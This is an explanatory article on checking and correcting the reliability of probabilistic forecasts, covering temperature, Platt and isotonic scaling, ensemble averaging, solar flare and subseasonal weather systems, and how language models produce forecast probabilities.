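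The 2020 paper gives the weight for class C as 12, but the settings listed in the 2018 paper give it as 4. About 19.6% of cases preceded a flare of at least class C. The formula turns this base rate into a forecast of 49% with a weight of 4 and 75% with a weight of 12. The true skill statistic can help decide between the two weights, because the threshold at which it peaks depends on the weight.

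### A quick test for reliability

Kubo (2019) proved in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* that if forecasts are reliable, the true skill statistic (also called the Peirce skill score) is highest when the warning threshold equals the base rate.

To see why, suppose we issue a warning whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold, and then lower the threshold slightly, so that cases with a forecast of x now get warnings as well. If the forecasts are reliable, a share x of these cases are events. Let N be the total number of cases and s the base rate. Each new hit raises the score by 1/(Ns), and each new false alarm lowers it by 1/(N(1 − s)). The change is worthwhile as long as

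x/s > (1 − x)/(1 − s)

which simplifies to x > s. We should therefore keep lowering the threshold until it reaches the base rate.

DeFN-R passes this test. Its score peaked at a threshold of 4% for class M and 22% for class C, close to the base rates of 3.2% and 19.6%. Deep Flare Net's score peaked at 52% for class M and 50% for class C. A weight changes the effective base rate and moves the peak to that new value, so the C-class peak at 50% fits a weight of 4 well and a weight of 12 poorly.

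A peak at the base rate does not prove that forecasts are reliable. The score peaks there as long as the event happens more often than the base rate after forecasts above that rate, and less often after forecasts below it. In Kubo's counterexample, the base rate is 10%, and the event happens with frequency 0.1^0.4 × x^0.6 after a forecast of x. The score peaks at 10% and a 10% forecast is correct, but after a forecast of 50% the event happens only 26% of the time.

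Kubo also checked ten published models that forecast flares of class C or above. The best threshold was within 5 percentage points of the base rate in the six models with fairly good reliability diagrams, and 15 to 39 points away in the four with poor ones. Comparing the best threshold with the base rate can therefore help find unreliable forecasts, especially when a paper reports the threshold but no reliability diagram. In a small record, though, chance can shift the best threshold.

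Kubo concludes that developers must adjust or train a system until its score peaks near the base rate. Retraining is not always necessary, because when the weight is known, dividing the forecast odds by it undoes the distortion. For example, a 90% forecast from a network with weight 50 has odds of 9. Dividing by 50 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of about 15%.

### Changing the training to prevent overconfidence

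Some researchers alter the loss to make networks less confident. A common method, label smoothing, replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. With two categories, the forecast that minimizes the loss for an event with true probability q is then 0.9q + 0.05. An event with a 1% chance gets a forecast of 5.9%, which makes the method a poor choice for rare events.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested label smoothing on images in 100 classes. It lowered the ECE from 21.7% to 9.2% when some classes were much rarer than others, but raised it from 6.0% to 11.0% when all classes were equally common. Label smoothing reduces confidence whether or not the network was overconfident.

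Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and others which found that changes to the loss improved reliability, but that the advantage disappeared once the researchers also corrected the probabilities after training. A correction after training also takes less compute, because it doesn't change the network's weights and can be fitted in seconds.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

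p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary probabilities (T = 1) are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A T above 1 makes forecasts less extreme. With T = 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. To correct underconfidence, a T below 1 makes forecasts more extreme, so the original logits with T = 0.5 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

We find T by minimizing cross-entropy on held-out cases. At the minimum, the average logit of the categories that occurred equals the average expected under the forecast probabilities. Suppose the network produced those same three logits for 100 months, of which 50 were above normal, 30 near normal and 20 below. The average logit of the outcomes is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. With T = 1, the average expected under the forecasts is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1, or about 1.58, which is too high. The two averages match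 when T is about 2.1.

With only one number to estimate, a modest held-out set will do. Guo and colleagues used between 872 and 25,000 cases. Here are some of their ECEs for the top category, before and after different corrections:

| Task | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Isotonic | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | ResNet | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
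| Photographs, 100 classes | ResNet | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | LeNet | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | ResNet | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 21.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | TreeLSTM | 6.7% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| News articles, 8 classes | DAN | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Temperature scaling did very well on the photographs, which suggests that most of the calibration error there was overconfidence shared across predictions. The differences in the last two rows mean little, because with about 2,200 test cases and 15 bins, chance alone can produce an ECE of up to roughly 3%.

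Dividing the logits by T never changes the order of the categories within a forecast, so the top category and the accuracy stay the same. With two categories, the order of the cases and the ROC area also stay the same. With three or more, the order of the cases can change. Take one forecast with logits of 2, 1.9 and −10, and another with 2, 0.9 and 0.9. Their top probabilities are 52% and 60%. With T = 4 they become 49% and 40%, so the first forecast now has the higher one.

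Temperature scaling's main weakness in yes-or-no forecasting is that it cannot change a forecast of 50%. Dividing two equal logits by T leaves them equal, so the method cannot repair a weighted network when events it forecasts at 50% happen 2% of the time. It can also fail if the held-out set is small and the network's top category is correct in every case. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T pushes every forecast toward certainty.

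Temperature scaling can also give poor results for less obvious reasons. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report a higher ECE with temperature scaling than without it, at 28.3% against 21.7% on the images with rare classes and 8.0% against 6.0% on the others. Accuracy was identical on the other images but differed on those with rare classes (45.4% against 47.6%). Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so those two figures must come from different trained networks, and part of the difference in ECE may have nothing to do with the correction. Poor results can also come from the software used to fit T. Berta and colleagues found that some common programs did not always find the best T, and they wrote a faster one that searches over 1/T, for which the loss has no misleading local minima.

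### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds the missing constant. For a yes-or-no event with log-odds z, it computes new log-odds

a × z + b

and converts them back to a probability. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. For a perfectly trained network with a weight of 50, the right correction is a = 1 and b = −log 50 = −3.91, which divides the odds by exactly 50. If the network is also overconfident, a will be below 1.

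Platt scaling preserves discrimination as long as a is positive, because the forecasts stay in the same order. The precision of the fit depends mostly on the number of events in the held-out set, and adding even ten thousand days without events would not help much. When events are rare, the standard error of b is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, even if a is known. With 25 events it is about 0.2, so the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

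The two parameters a and b can only stretch and shift the log-odds. If a network's 10% and 90% forecasts are right but its 50% forecasts are much too high, no choice of a and b will correct the 50% forecasts without changing at least one of the others. Isotonic regression can correct them separately. It uses the same pool-adjacent-violators algorithm as the CORP diagram, but applies the resulting frequencies to new forecasts as a lookup table.

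Isotonic regression's flexibility requires more data. In the earlier example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 with outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1 became 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Applied to new cases, this correction would change every forecast of 0.1 to 0, and the logarithmic penalty would be infinite if the event happened even once. The problem often arises in the lowest and highest groups even with large records, because a rare event may be absent from all the lowest forecasts. Limiting the corrected probabilities to, say, 1–99% is a crude but sensible precaution. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two forecasts, but it gives some different forecasts the same corrected value, which loses resolution if their true frequencies differ.

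In the table of ECEs, isotonic regression did worse than temperature scaling with 100 or 200 classes. When there are several classes, it has to correct each one separately and then rescale the results to add up to 1, which can change which class is ranked highest. Guo and colleagues found that this tended to reduce accuracy. For a yes-or-no event with many recorded cases, Berta and colleagues consider isotonic regression a good option, particularly for models other than neural networks, but they too warn about overfitting.

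### Isotonic regression in a working flare system

Abduallah and Wang (2024), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Operational Flare Forecasting*, use isotonic regression to adjust the flare probabilities that their system, SolarFlareNet, publishes daily on the web. The system uses nine magnetic measurements of each active region to forecast flares within 24, 48 and 72 hours. Separate networks forecast flares of at least class C, class M and class M5 (half the brightness of the lowest X-class flare).

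Isotonic regression improved the scores for all three classes and all three periods. For flares of class M or above within 24 hours, the Brier score fell from 0.281 to 0.244, and the Brier skill score rose from 0.49 to 0.52. But these figures can't all be right. A Brier score of 0.244 with a skill of 0.52 implies that the base-rate forecast scored 0.51, but its score for a yes-or-no event can't be worse than 0.25. Only 3% of cases in this data set were positive, so the base-rate forecast should have scored about 0.03, far better than the network. The correction seems to have helped, but the size of the improvement is unclear. Abduallah and Wang also don't specify which data they used to fit the correction, and fitting it to the test cases would have exaggerated its benefit.

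Most of the cases came from the hours before a recorded flare of some size, and the sample included only ten active regions without flares. As a result, 53% of the 24-hour cases were positive for class C or above, compared with 19.6% in the data for Deep Flare Net. Isotonic regression matches probabilities to the frequencies in the sample used to fit it, so the published probabilities may be too high if quiet regions are more common in daily use than in that sample. The live system's forecasts were 89% accurate a day ahead, but this doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls.

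### Correcting several categories

A single temperature treats all categories alike, so it cannot correct a network that gives too much probability to near-normal months and too little to the other two categories. Vector scaling multiplies each category's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant. For example, suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 for above, near and below normal. Subtracting 0.7 from the near-normal logit roughly halves that category's probability relative to the others, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10.

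Matrix scaling goes further and lets every new logit depend on all the old ones:

new logits = W × z + b

Here W is a square table of multipliers, and b is a list of constants. Matrix scaling can correct errors between particular pairs of categories, such as consistently giving one category probability that belongs to another. It has K² + K parameters for K categories, which is 12 for three categories and 10,100 for a hundred. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images for their 100-class networks, and matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. With ten classes and the same number of images, it worked about as well as the simpler methods.

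Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the same kind of formula to the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also works for models that don't produce logits. To limit overfitting, it penalizes the constants and the entries of W that mix categories. With a strong penalty, the method behaves much like using a separate multiplier for each category, while a weak penalty leaves it nearly as flexible as matrix scaling.

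Any of these methods can change the top category, so we need to check accuracy again afterward. They may also help more than the ECEs in the table suggest, because those ECEs cover only the top category. For forecasts in thirds or fifths with a few hundred independent cases, it is reasonable to start with temperature scaling, then add a constant for each category, and keep the constants only if they improve a proper score on data not used for either the network or the correction.

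Correcting a network's probabilities requires three separate sets of cases, one each for training, correction and testing. If a random split puts hourly images of the same solar active region in all three sets, even an overfitted correction will look good in testing.

### Averaging several networks

Instead of correcting one network, forecasters can train several from different random starting points, called a deep ensemble, and average their probabilities. The averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the individual networks, because the average squared error of the individual forecasts equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance between them. For example, if two networks forecast 90% and 50% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference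 of 0.04 is the variance.

Averaging needs no held-out data, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. Unlike the other corrections, it can add resolution, because different networks may pick up different information. The average may rank the cases differently from any one network and may favor a different top category. Averaging also moves forecasts away from 0 and 1 wherever the networks disagree. This helps if the networks are overconfident, but if they are already reliable it makes the average underconfident, as in the earlier example of two reliable forecasters. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks share. For example, ten flare networks with a weight of 50 would all forecast too many flares, and so would their average.

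Cheaper versions average several variants of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network for each forecast, and SWAG draws random sets of weights similar to those the network had late in training. Ray and Srivastava compared both with temperature scaling and with their own method, VOLTA, on images in ten classes. The results table gives these ECEs:

| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
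|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | 1.0% | 87.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, average of 10 | 1.9% | 87.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.7% | 87.0% |
| SWAG, average of 10 | 9.4% | 88.4% |

SWAG has the second-best accuracy in the full comparison but a high ECE, which shows that averaging does not ensure reliability. The table also shows that the paper's summary, quoted earlier, is wrong to put the competing methods' ECEs between 4.4% and 10.2%.

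VOLTA itself uses temperature scaling. Its lead over the other methods is hard to interpret because it started from image features that another network had learned from over a million photographs, while the competing methods used a small network trained from scratch. Each result is also an average of only three training runs.

Ray and Srivastava removed parts of a fuller version of VOLTA one at a time and found that four extra terms in the loss made no measurable difference. Leaving out temperature scaling altogether raised the ECE from 2.4% to 3.9%, though with three runs this could be chance. Fixing the temperature at 1 lowered the ECE to 0.7%. The paper describes this last variant in one place as fixing the temperature during training and in another as skipping the correction afterwards, so it is unclear which step was unnecessary.

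Averaging and recalibration can be combined, but the order matters. If we recalibrate each network first and then average their forecasts, the result will usually be underconfident. It is better to average first and then fit a temperature or Platt correction to the averaged forecasts, using held-out cases.

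## How do weather services check and use these probabilities?

Subseasonal forecasts, which look two to six weeks ahead, are among the hardest that weather services make. By then most of the information in the atmosphere's starting state is gone, and the slower influence of the oceans and land is still weak. Farmers, power companies and water managers still have to plan that far ahead, so forecasters give them probabilities for categories, usually thirds or fifths of the historical record. With so little signal, reliable probabilities will rarely be far from the base rate.

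### From an ensemble to category probabilities

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model of the atmosphere 101 times for each subseasonal forecast. The runs differ slightly in their starting conditions and in random changes to the model's physics. Meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. The probability of a category is the share of members that fall in it. For example, if 40 of the 101 members put next month's temperature in the highest fifth, the forecast probability is about 40%.

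The result depends on where the boundaries between the categories lie. If the temperature at a location averages 10 °C for the time of year, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the boundaries between thirds are about 9.1 and 10.9 °C. If the model runs 1 °C too cold, an ensemble with no information about the coming weeks will still give probabilities of about 53%, 30% and 18% for below, near and above normal.

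To prevent this, forecasters run the current model for the same time of year in each of the past 20 years and take the boundaries from these reforecasts, also called hindcasts. In the example, the model's own boundaries are 8.1 and 9.9 °C, so the uninformative ensemble now gives each category a probability of one third. Forecasters still classify the actual weather using boundaries from observations. They also calculate separate model boundaries for each lead time, because a model can drift further from reality the longer it runs. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) uses this method to compare a machine-learning system with ECMWF's, and removes the linear trend from temperatures so that warming does not count as skill.

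Using the model's own category boundaries brings the average probability of each category close to its base rate, but it does not ensure that events forecast at 60% happen 60% of the time. If the ensemble members are too similar, the forecasts will still be overconfident.

The method can make forecasts worse. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* compares both kinds of boundary for ECMWF's forecasts of 2016–2024, using the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). Switching to the model's own boundaries raised the score from negative to positive for temperature and air pressure, but lowered it from about 0.02 to nearly zero for rain.

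The number of ensemble members also affects the score. Suppose an unlimited number of runs would give a probability F of falling below a particular boundary. With M members, sampling adds F(1 − F)/M to the expected squared error at that boundary. If the forecasts are reliable, the expected squared error with unlimited runs is F(1 − F), so sampling multiplies the expected ranked probability score by 1 + 1/M. An ensemble with no information would therefore have an RPSS of −1/M, which is about −0.01 with 101 members, −0.02 with 51 and −0.09 with 11. "Fair" versions of the score, such as the one in *S2S-JEPA*, remove this penalty.

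Penalties of this size matter when skill is only a few hundredths. In *QuantWeather* (2026), a system that needs only eight ensemble members kept positive skill for rain, while competing models with reduced ensembles had mostly negative skill. Unless the score corrects for ensemble size, using eight members lowers a reliable forecast's skill score by about 0.12, which is more than the total skill of most forecasts at this range.

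We can also calculate how sharp reliable forecasts with low skill should be. For reliable forecasts, the Brier skill score equals the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes. If an event has a base rate of 20%, the outcome variance is 0.16. A skill score of 0.05 then means a forecast variance of 0.008, or a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so most forecasts would lie between about 10% and 30%. A system with this skill that often forecasts 60% is probably overconfident.

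### A neural network corrects the ensemble

In 2021, the World Meteorological Organization held the S2S AI Challenge, a competition to improve subseasonal forecasts with machine learning. Horat and Lerch (2023), in *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales*, used the competition's data to train neural networks that correct ECMWF's forecasts. The networks give the probabilities that average temperature and total rainfall over weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6 will each fall in the lower, middle or upper third of the historical record.

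Their best design overall was a UNet, a network developed for dividing medical images into regions. It shrinks a map of the globe in steps to detect large patterns, then restores it to full size using details saved from the earlier steps. The last layer applies a softmax to give three probabilities for each grid cell. The inputs come from the average of ECMWF's ensemble and include the distance from that average to each category boundary and maps of variables such as air pressure. They don't include the spread among the ensemble members, so the network has to learn the uncertainty from past outcomes.

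Horat and Lerch had only about 1,000 global forecasts from 2000–2019 for training. They trained ten networks with cross-entropy, holding out a different pair of years for each to decide when to stop training, and averaged their forecasts. For the global UNet, the average had almost 30% more skill than a typical individual network.

They tested the averaged forecasts using 53 weekly forecasts from 2020. They also had to repair the official benchmark because missing values meant its three rain probabilities did not always add up to 1. The table shows the average RPSS over land, excluding Antarctica.

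| Forecast | ECMWF, repaired benchmark | Global UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, weeks 3–4 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Temperature, weeks 5–6 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| Rain, weeks 3–4 | −0.004 | 0.024 |
| Rain, weeks 5–6 | −0.019 | 0.010 |

The network beat the base rate overall in all four cases, but its temperature forecasts for the southern mid-latitudes did worse than it. These results would have placed the network among the top three entries in the competition. The winning team combined corrected forecasts from several weather centres, which probably accounts for much of its lead.

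Horat and Lerch checked reliability separately, using the calibration simplex. For ECMWF's forecasts, the dots were shifted from the centres of their hexagons towards the centre of the triangle, which indicates overconfidence. The network's corrected forecasts were less sharp, with probabilities closer to equal thirds, and more reliable, with dots near the centres of their hexagons. Their probability of near-normal conditions rarely differed much from one third.

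Part of the gain in RPSS must come from this better reliability. Horat and Lerch do not split the score into reliability and resolution, so it is unclear how much the network improved resolution. They warn that a year of weekly forecasts is too short for firm conclusions about particular regions. Successive forecasts also cover overlapping two-week periods, so the 53 forecasts provide less evidence than 53 independent ones would.

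### A competition on future weather

Researchers who test a model on past years may have adjusted it, even unintentionally, to fit weather they already know. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest avoids this problem because teams submit their forecasts before the weather happens. Since August 2025, they have submitted global forecasts every week for days 19–25 and 26–32. Each forecast gives the probability that temperature and rain over land, and air pressure everywhere, will fall in each fifth of the historical record.

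ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains how the organisers set the category boundaries. For each date and place, they use 100 weekly values from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. These values cover 20 years, with five dates per year within four days of the target date. Even if the values were independent, the true chance of falling in the lowest fifth would typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points. The actual error is larger because overlapping weeks are not independent. A small mismatch between forecasts and frequencies in any one place may therefore come from the boundaries.

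Competitive periods last 13 weeks, and teams should make only minimal changes to their models during that time, according to ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*. A team may enter up to three models, and ECMWF ranks it by the RPSS of the best one, so teams with several entries have more chances to rank well by luck. The organisers add up the scores over all places and weeks before calculating the RPSS, whereas Horat and Lerch calculated it for each place and then averaged. The categories and forecast periods also differ, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

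The leaderboards do not score reliability separately, but teams find it hard to achieve. When ECMWF asked them about problems in developing their models, they named calibrating the probabilities as one of the main ones (*Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results*, ECMWF, 2026).

The base rate is hard to beat at this range. ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* compared physics-based systems from six weather centres and found that only ECMWF's and Canada's consistently beat it. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, report that five competing models beat the base rate at both lead times in September–November 2025, and seven did in December–February. They took this as a sign that teams were improving their systems. A later analysis for the advisory board found that most of the increase in skilful models came from new entries, while the number of skilful established models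 stayed fairly stable.

The competition's most consistent winner, MicroDuet, corrects ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. It was significantly better than those forecasts for every variable and lead time over the first two periods. The best systems that used no physics-based forecast had a clear advantage only for rain.

### AIFS-SUBS

ECMWF's own AIFS-SUBS, a neural network with about 230 million adjustable weights, is one of the systems without a physics-based forecast. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026, *AIFS-SUBS*) trained it to forecast global weather one day ahead from today's and yesterday's weather. It forecasts further ahead by using each forecast as input for the next. Random noise added inside the network makes the ensemble members differ.

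The loss used in training is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the ranked probability score to every possible boundary. For an ensemble, the fair version of the CRPS is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between members. If the outcome is 12 °C and two members both forecast 10 °C, the score is 2. If they forecast 10 and 14 °C, the average error is still 2, but half the distance between them is also 2, so the score improves to 0. Too much spread also worsens the score on average, because randomly placed members will often land far off on the same side of the outcome.

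This loss rewards reliable ensembles, but only at the lead times used in training. Schloer and colleagues trained the network on one-day forecasts and then on three-day sequences, and found that longer sequences did not help. A forecast for week 4 takes about 30 steps, during which errors in the ensemble's spread can accumulate, so its reliability at that range needs to be tested separately.

For the AI Weather Quest, the team ran 200 members each week and took the category boundaries from 1,000 reforecasts for each target date. Over 29 weeks, the network and ECMWF's physics-based model had about the same average RPSS. The physics-based model was better for temperature, and the network was significantly better for rain in week 3. In a test on 2007–2011, which was left out of training, AIFS-SUBS roughly matched the physics-based model's CRPS at most lead times and generally had smaller biases.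 That test was somewhat easier than forecasting the future because the training data included years before and after the test period.

On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced that the AIFS-SUBS system was running experimentally in real time. ECMWF has published its forecast charts and the network's weights. One chart shows Christmas week about 1 °C warmer than normal over most of Europe, and its caption says that week 4 forecasts are very uncertain and that the map only indicates a shift in likelihood. Computing an AIFS-SUBS member takes about 200 times less energy than computing one from the physics-based model, so ensembles of 1,000 members are feasible. By the 1/M rule, going from 101 members to 1,000 would raise the RPSS by about 0.009, but it would not correct overconfidence.

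### Probabilistic bias correction

MicroDuet uses a method called probabilistic bias correction (PBC), which Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues describe in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. PBC is machine learning but not a neural network. It starts from the cumulative probabilities of an existing forecast, such as the probability that the week will fall in the lowest two fifths, and corrects them in four steps:

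1. The first correction removes the average bias. For each place, the program looks at forecasts for the same time of year over the past 20 years and subtracts the average forecast minus the observed frequency. If the lowest fifth received 30% on average but occurred 22% of the time, a new forecast of 45% becomes 37%.
2. A separate correction uses linear regression to predict whether the weather fell below each boundary. Its inputs are the original forecast, the base rate for that date and two recent observations from the same place. For example, the regression might give a weight of 0.4 to the forecast and 0.6 to the base rate. A forecast of 60% for the lowest two fifths, whose base rate is 40%, then becomes 48%.
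3. The program makes the cumulative probabilities consistent. If a correction gives 30% for the lowest fifth but 28% for the lowest two together, isotonic regression changes both to 29%. This never worsens the ranked probability score, whatever the outcome.
4. The final forecast is the average of the two corrected forecasts.

Unlike the first correction, which shifts every forecast for a boundary by the same amount, the regression can fix overconfidence by giving the original forecast a weight below 1. It also uses information from recent weather. On its own, the regression improved on ECMWF's forecasts with model boundaries in every case except air pressure in week 4, while the first correction brought smaller gains.

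Over 2016–2024, PBC raised the RPSS of those ECMWF forecasts by 26–37% for temperature and 16–32% for pressure. The uncorrected forecasts had scored 0.07–0.10 for temperature and 0.06–0.11 for pressure. For rain, PBC roughly tripled the uncorrected score of 0.02. The program was refitted every day using only data that would have been available at the time.

PBC can also correct a neural network's forecasts. In 2025, it doubled the average RPSS of AIFS-SUBS, which had been 0.03. Another network, PoET, adjusts each member of ECMWF's ensemble while taking the other members into account. In 2024, PBC raised PoET's skill by 5–7% for temperature, 15–23% for pressure and 68–98% for rain, where PoET's skill had been only 0.03–0.04.

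MicroDuet combines these systems differently for each variable:

- For temperature, it averages PBC applied to ECMWF's ensemble and PBC applied to PoET.
- For pressure, it uses only PBC applied to PoET.
- For rain, it uses only PBC applied to ECMWF's ensemble, so no neural network is involved.

In September–November 2025, MicroDuet came first for all three variables at both lead times, ahead of systems from 34 teams. Its RPSS for rain was 0.06–0.07, while the forecasts from all six weather centres, with model boundaries, did worse than the base rate. It also came first at both lead times in December–February. Two of the paper's co-authors work at ECMWF and one of them helps run the competition, but the organisers publish the submitted forecasts and the scoring programs, so others can check the results.

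Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, says the method doubled forecasting accuracy. If an RPSS doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, the forecast's error falls from 97% to 94% of the base-rate forecast's error. That improvement may be valuable over many decisions, but a user would hardly notice it in any single week.

### Extremes and floods

For extreme weather, Guan and colleagues fitted PBC to twenty categories instead of five, so that the highest and lowest each had a base rate of 5%. In week 3, PBC raised the Brier skill score by 51% for extreme heat, from 0.07 to about 0.11, and by 39% for extremely high pressure, from 0.05 to about 0.07. If the heat forecasts were reliable, a skill of 0.11 would mean that the forecast probabilities had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Forecasts above 50% would be rare, so a user would have to decide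 whether a probability such as 15% justifies acting, based on what the action costs and what it could prevent.

The paper also tests rain forecasts for more than 2,400 floods between 2016 and 2026. For each flood, it scores the forecast probability of rainfall in the top 5% of the record, over a box extending 10 degrees in every direction from the flood's centre. ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts had a Brier skill of 0.04–0.06. PBC raised this by 76–92%, while using boundaries from the model's own past forecasts reduced it to near zero. For 88 severe floods, PBC raised skill by 86–150%.

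Because the test selects weeks when a flood happened, it favours systems that forecast heavy rain too often. If rainfall reached the top 5% in 10% of the grid cells in these boxes during flood weeks, a forecast of 10% everywhere, every week, would get a Brier skill of about 0.03 in the test without any information about individual floods. Over all weeks, the same forecast would do worse than the base rate. PBC's skill for extreme rain was also positive over all weeks of 2016–2024, so its advantage does not come only from this selection. But the flood scores cannot show whether its probabilities are reliable.

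Subseasonal forecasts have already been useful. Talib and colleagues report that seasonal forecasts missed the disastrous Kenyan floods of 2018, while subseasonal rainfall forecasts gave a clear warning in time to prepare. They say that turning the new systems' improvements into guidance that national weather services can issue remains a challenge.

### Which systems have had their reliability checked

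A higher RPSS does not by itself show better reliability, and the papers differ in how much they report about reliability separately:

| System | Method | Separate check of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Global UNet | Neural network that corrects an ensemble | Calibration simplex |
| AIFS-SUBS | Neural network that forecasts the weather | None for the category probabilities |
| PoET, as used in MicroDuet | Neural network that corrects each member | None in the PBC paper |
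| PBC | Bias subtraction and linear regression | Average bias in each fifth |

PBC's maps of average bias show that, overall, its probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies than ECMWF's. Low average bias is a weak form of reliability. Someone who forecasts 0% or 40% at random, equally often, for an event with a 20% base rate has no average bias, even though the event happens 20% of the time after either forecast.

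PBC warrants a closer check because it averages two corrected forecasts without recalibrating the result, which can leave the probabilities underconfident. For temperature, MicroDuet then averages two PBC forecasts. A reliability diagram for each category boundary would show whether the averaging has made the probabilities underconfident. Anyone can draw these diagrams from the published competition forecasts, although a few 13-week periods provide limited evidence.

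Researchers do not always distinguish reliability from resolution. *QuantWeather* treats maps of higher RPSS and Brier skill as a sign of "more reliable probabilistic forecasts", but better resolution could produce the same maps.

### Thunderstorms in the next three hours

At short range the signal is much stronger, and reliability is easier to test. In *Physical Scales Matter*, Metzl, Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to forecast thunderstorms around the Alps up to three hours ahead. The networks use the two latest satellite images and lightning records to compute the probability of lightning within 15 km of each point on a grid with about 1 km spacing, during a 15-minute period. This event has a base rate of about 1%.

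One set of networks used only these observations, while the other also used a simple extrapolation of where the wind would carry the clouds and lightning. Their Brier skill scores, averaged over all lead times, were 0.320 and 0.324. The difference came entirely from the two longest lead times and was largest at three hours, when the extrapolation raised the score by about 11%. By then, strong winds can bring in storms from outside the area that the network uses for each point.

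In the reliability diagrams, both networks were well calibrated at 30 minutes, and many forecasts were close to 0 or 100%. At three hours, forecasts near 0 or 100% were harder to get right. The network without the extrapolation was overconfident for probabilities between 30% and 85%, while the network with it was reliable up to about 80% but increasingly overconfident above that. A user who sends out warnings at 60% could therefore trust the probability only from the network with the extrapolation.

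The good calibration at 30 minutes is somewhat surprising, because Metzl and colleagues discarded many map sections without lightning from the training data, which raised the share of lightning points from about 1% to 5%. If they had instead discarded individual points without lightning at random, the networks would have learned odds about 4.5 times too high. Discarding whole sections distorts the probabilities less, because it leaves the frequencies within stormy sections unchanged. The distortion is greatest when the network cannot predict whether a section will have any lightning. This happens more often three hours ahead, so the sampling may have contributed to the overconfidence in those forecasts.

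The test set has about 126,000 map sections, but they overlap and come from only 55 days in the summers of 2018 and 2019. A single large storm can affect thousands of forecasts, so consistency bars for these diagrams should come from resampling whole days.

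## Do language models give reliable probabilities for world events?

Language models can forecast elections, company results and interest rates from a question in plain English. By late 2026, the best forecasting systems built around them were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence about whether the models' probabilities are reliable, and most of it concerns models from 2025.

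### Three ways to get a probability

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its softmax gives a probability to every possible token, so the model's built-in probabilities are for words, while a forecaster needs one for an event. There are three common ways to get it:

- Ask the model to write a probability, such as "70%".
- Ask for a yes or no, and read off the probability that the softmax gave to the token "yes".
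- Ask for a yes or no many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answer is "yes".

A model's stated probability, the agreement among its sampled answers, and its token probability can be very different. Suppose a model reasons in writing before it answers, and its reasoning always arrives at a 60% chance, which it gives as its stated probability. If it has to choose between yes and no, it will probably answer "yes" every time, so agreement among the samples gives nearly 100%. The token probability will also be close to 100%, because after reasoning that favours "yes", the model is almost certain to write "yes" next. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cites a 2023 study by Tian and others which found that stated confidence often diverges from token probabilities.

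Most forecasting tests use the probability that the model states in its answer. The model produces this number by predicting text, and learning to predict what people write does not by itself make the number match how often events happen. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) investigates another option, estimating the chance that an answer is correct from the numbers inside the network.

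### What a forecasting system adds

A language model's training data end at some date, so a forecasting system has to supply newer information. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs simple bots that search for news and put a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines. Following the prompt, the model describes how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about, then writes a probability. Each bot repeats this five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

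More elaborate systems let the model direct the search. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), several copies of a model each choose their next search based on what they have found. The system combines their reasoning into one probability and corrects it with Platt scaling. The paper shows that Platt scaling is equivalent to certain kinds of "extremizing", which means moving forecasts away from 50%. For example, raising the odds to the power 1.5 changes 70% to 78%. Extremizing can offset the underconfidence that averaging tends to cause. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and limit extreme values.

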